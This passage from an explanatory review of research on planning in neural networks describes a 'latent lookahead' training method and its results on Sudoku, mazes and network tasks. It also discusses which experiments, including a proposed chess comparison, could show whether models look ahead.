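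Latent lookahead, a training method from Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, makes the vectors represent the future directly. Before writing a token, the model produces a series of vectors. Training rewards the first for predicting the next token, the second for predicting the one after it, and so on:

L = L(next token) + L(latent), with L(latent) = −Σ log p(z(j) → x(i + j)),

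where z(j) is the j-th vector, x(i + j) is the token j places ahead, and the sum runs over all the vectors. Later vectors can influence earlier ones. The model chooses its next token from the first vector, so its view of the future can affect the present choice.

The researchers trained small two-layer transformers and compared them with ordinary transformers and with others given meaningless pause tokens instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

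| Task | Latent lookahead | Pause tokens | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 93.5 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 35.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Finding a connection in a network | 91.8 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| Maze | 21.5 | 19.5 | 18.5 |

An ordinary transformer with 32 layers reached only 80.0% on the small Sudokus, so depth alone does not explain the gain there. The result on mazes, the task closest to Sokoban, is much weaker. The method solved only six more of the 200 test mazes than ordinary training did. When Noci and colleagues added the method to existing language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on maths and logic were mixed.

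Future tokens are easy to decode from these vectors, but that can't show that planning emerged by itself, because training put the tokens there. The way the predictions change is more informative. In one Sudoku example, the first vector's prediction moved steadily towards the right digit as the model added more vectors. Accuracy was also lower when later vectors could not influence earlier ones. Both results suggest that the model uses its predictions of later cells to choose the digit for the current one. The paper's main text reports no edits to the vectors. A more direct test would be to replace a later vector with one from another puzzle and check whether the first digit changes to fit.

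### Which comparisons isolate one property

Only two of these comparisons vary recurrence while keeping the task and most of the training the same: the DRC against the ResNets in Sokoban, and looped against ordinary transformers on the ring. Even in these two, the networks without recurrence were sometimes much larger, and the ordinary transformer needed a different learning rate.

No study compares networks that differ only in board alignment. The closest comparison is in chess, where researchers have studied both Leela and models that read lists of moves. But Leela receives the position directly and learned from search, while a move-list model has to reconstruct the position and learns from recorded games. If a probe found future moves only in Leela, any of these differences could be responsible.

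A fairer test would train two transformers of the same size to predict the same moves from the same chess games, giving one the squares of the board and the other the list of moves. If probes and edits revealed future moves in both, the board would mainly help researchers know where to look. If these methods worked only in the network given the squares, researchers would still have to check whether the other network plans in a form that the probes' labels did not cover. Comparing the two on puzzles that require a sacrifice would help, since a network that does not look ahead should solve far fewer of them.
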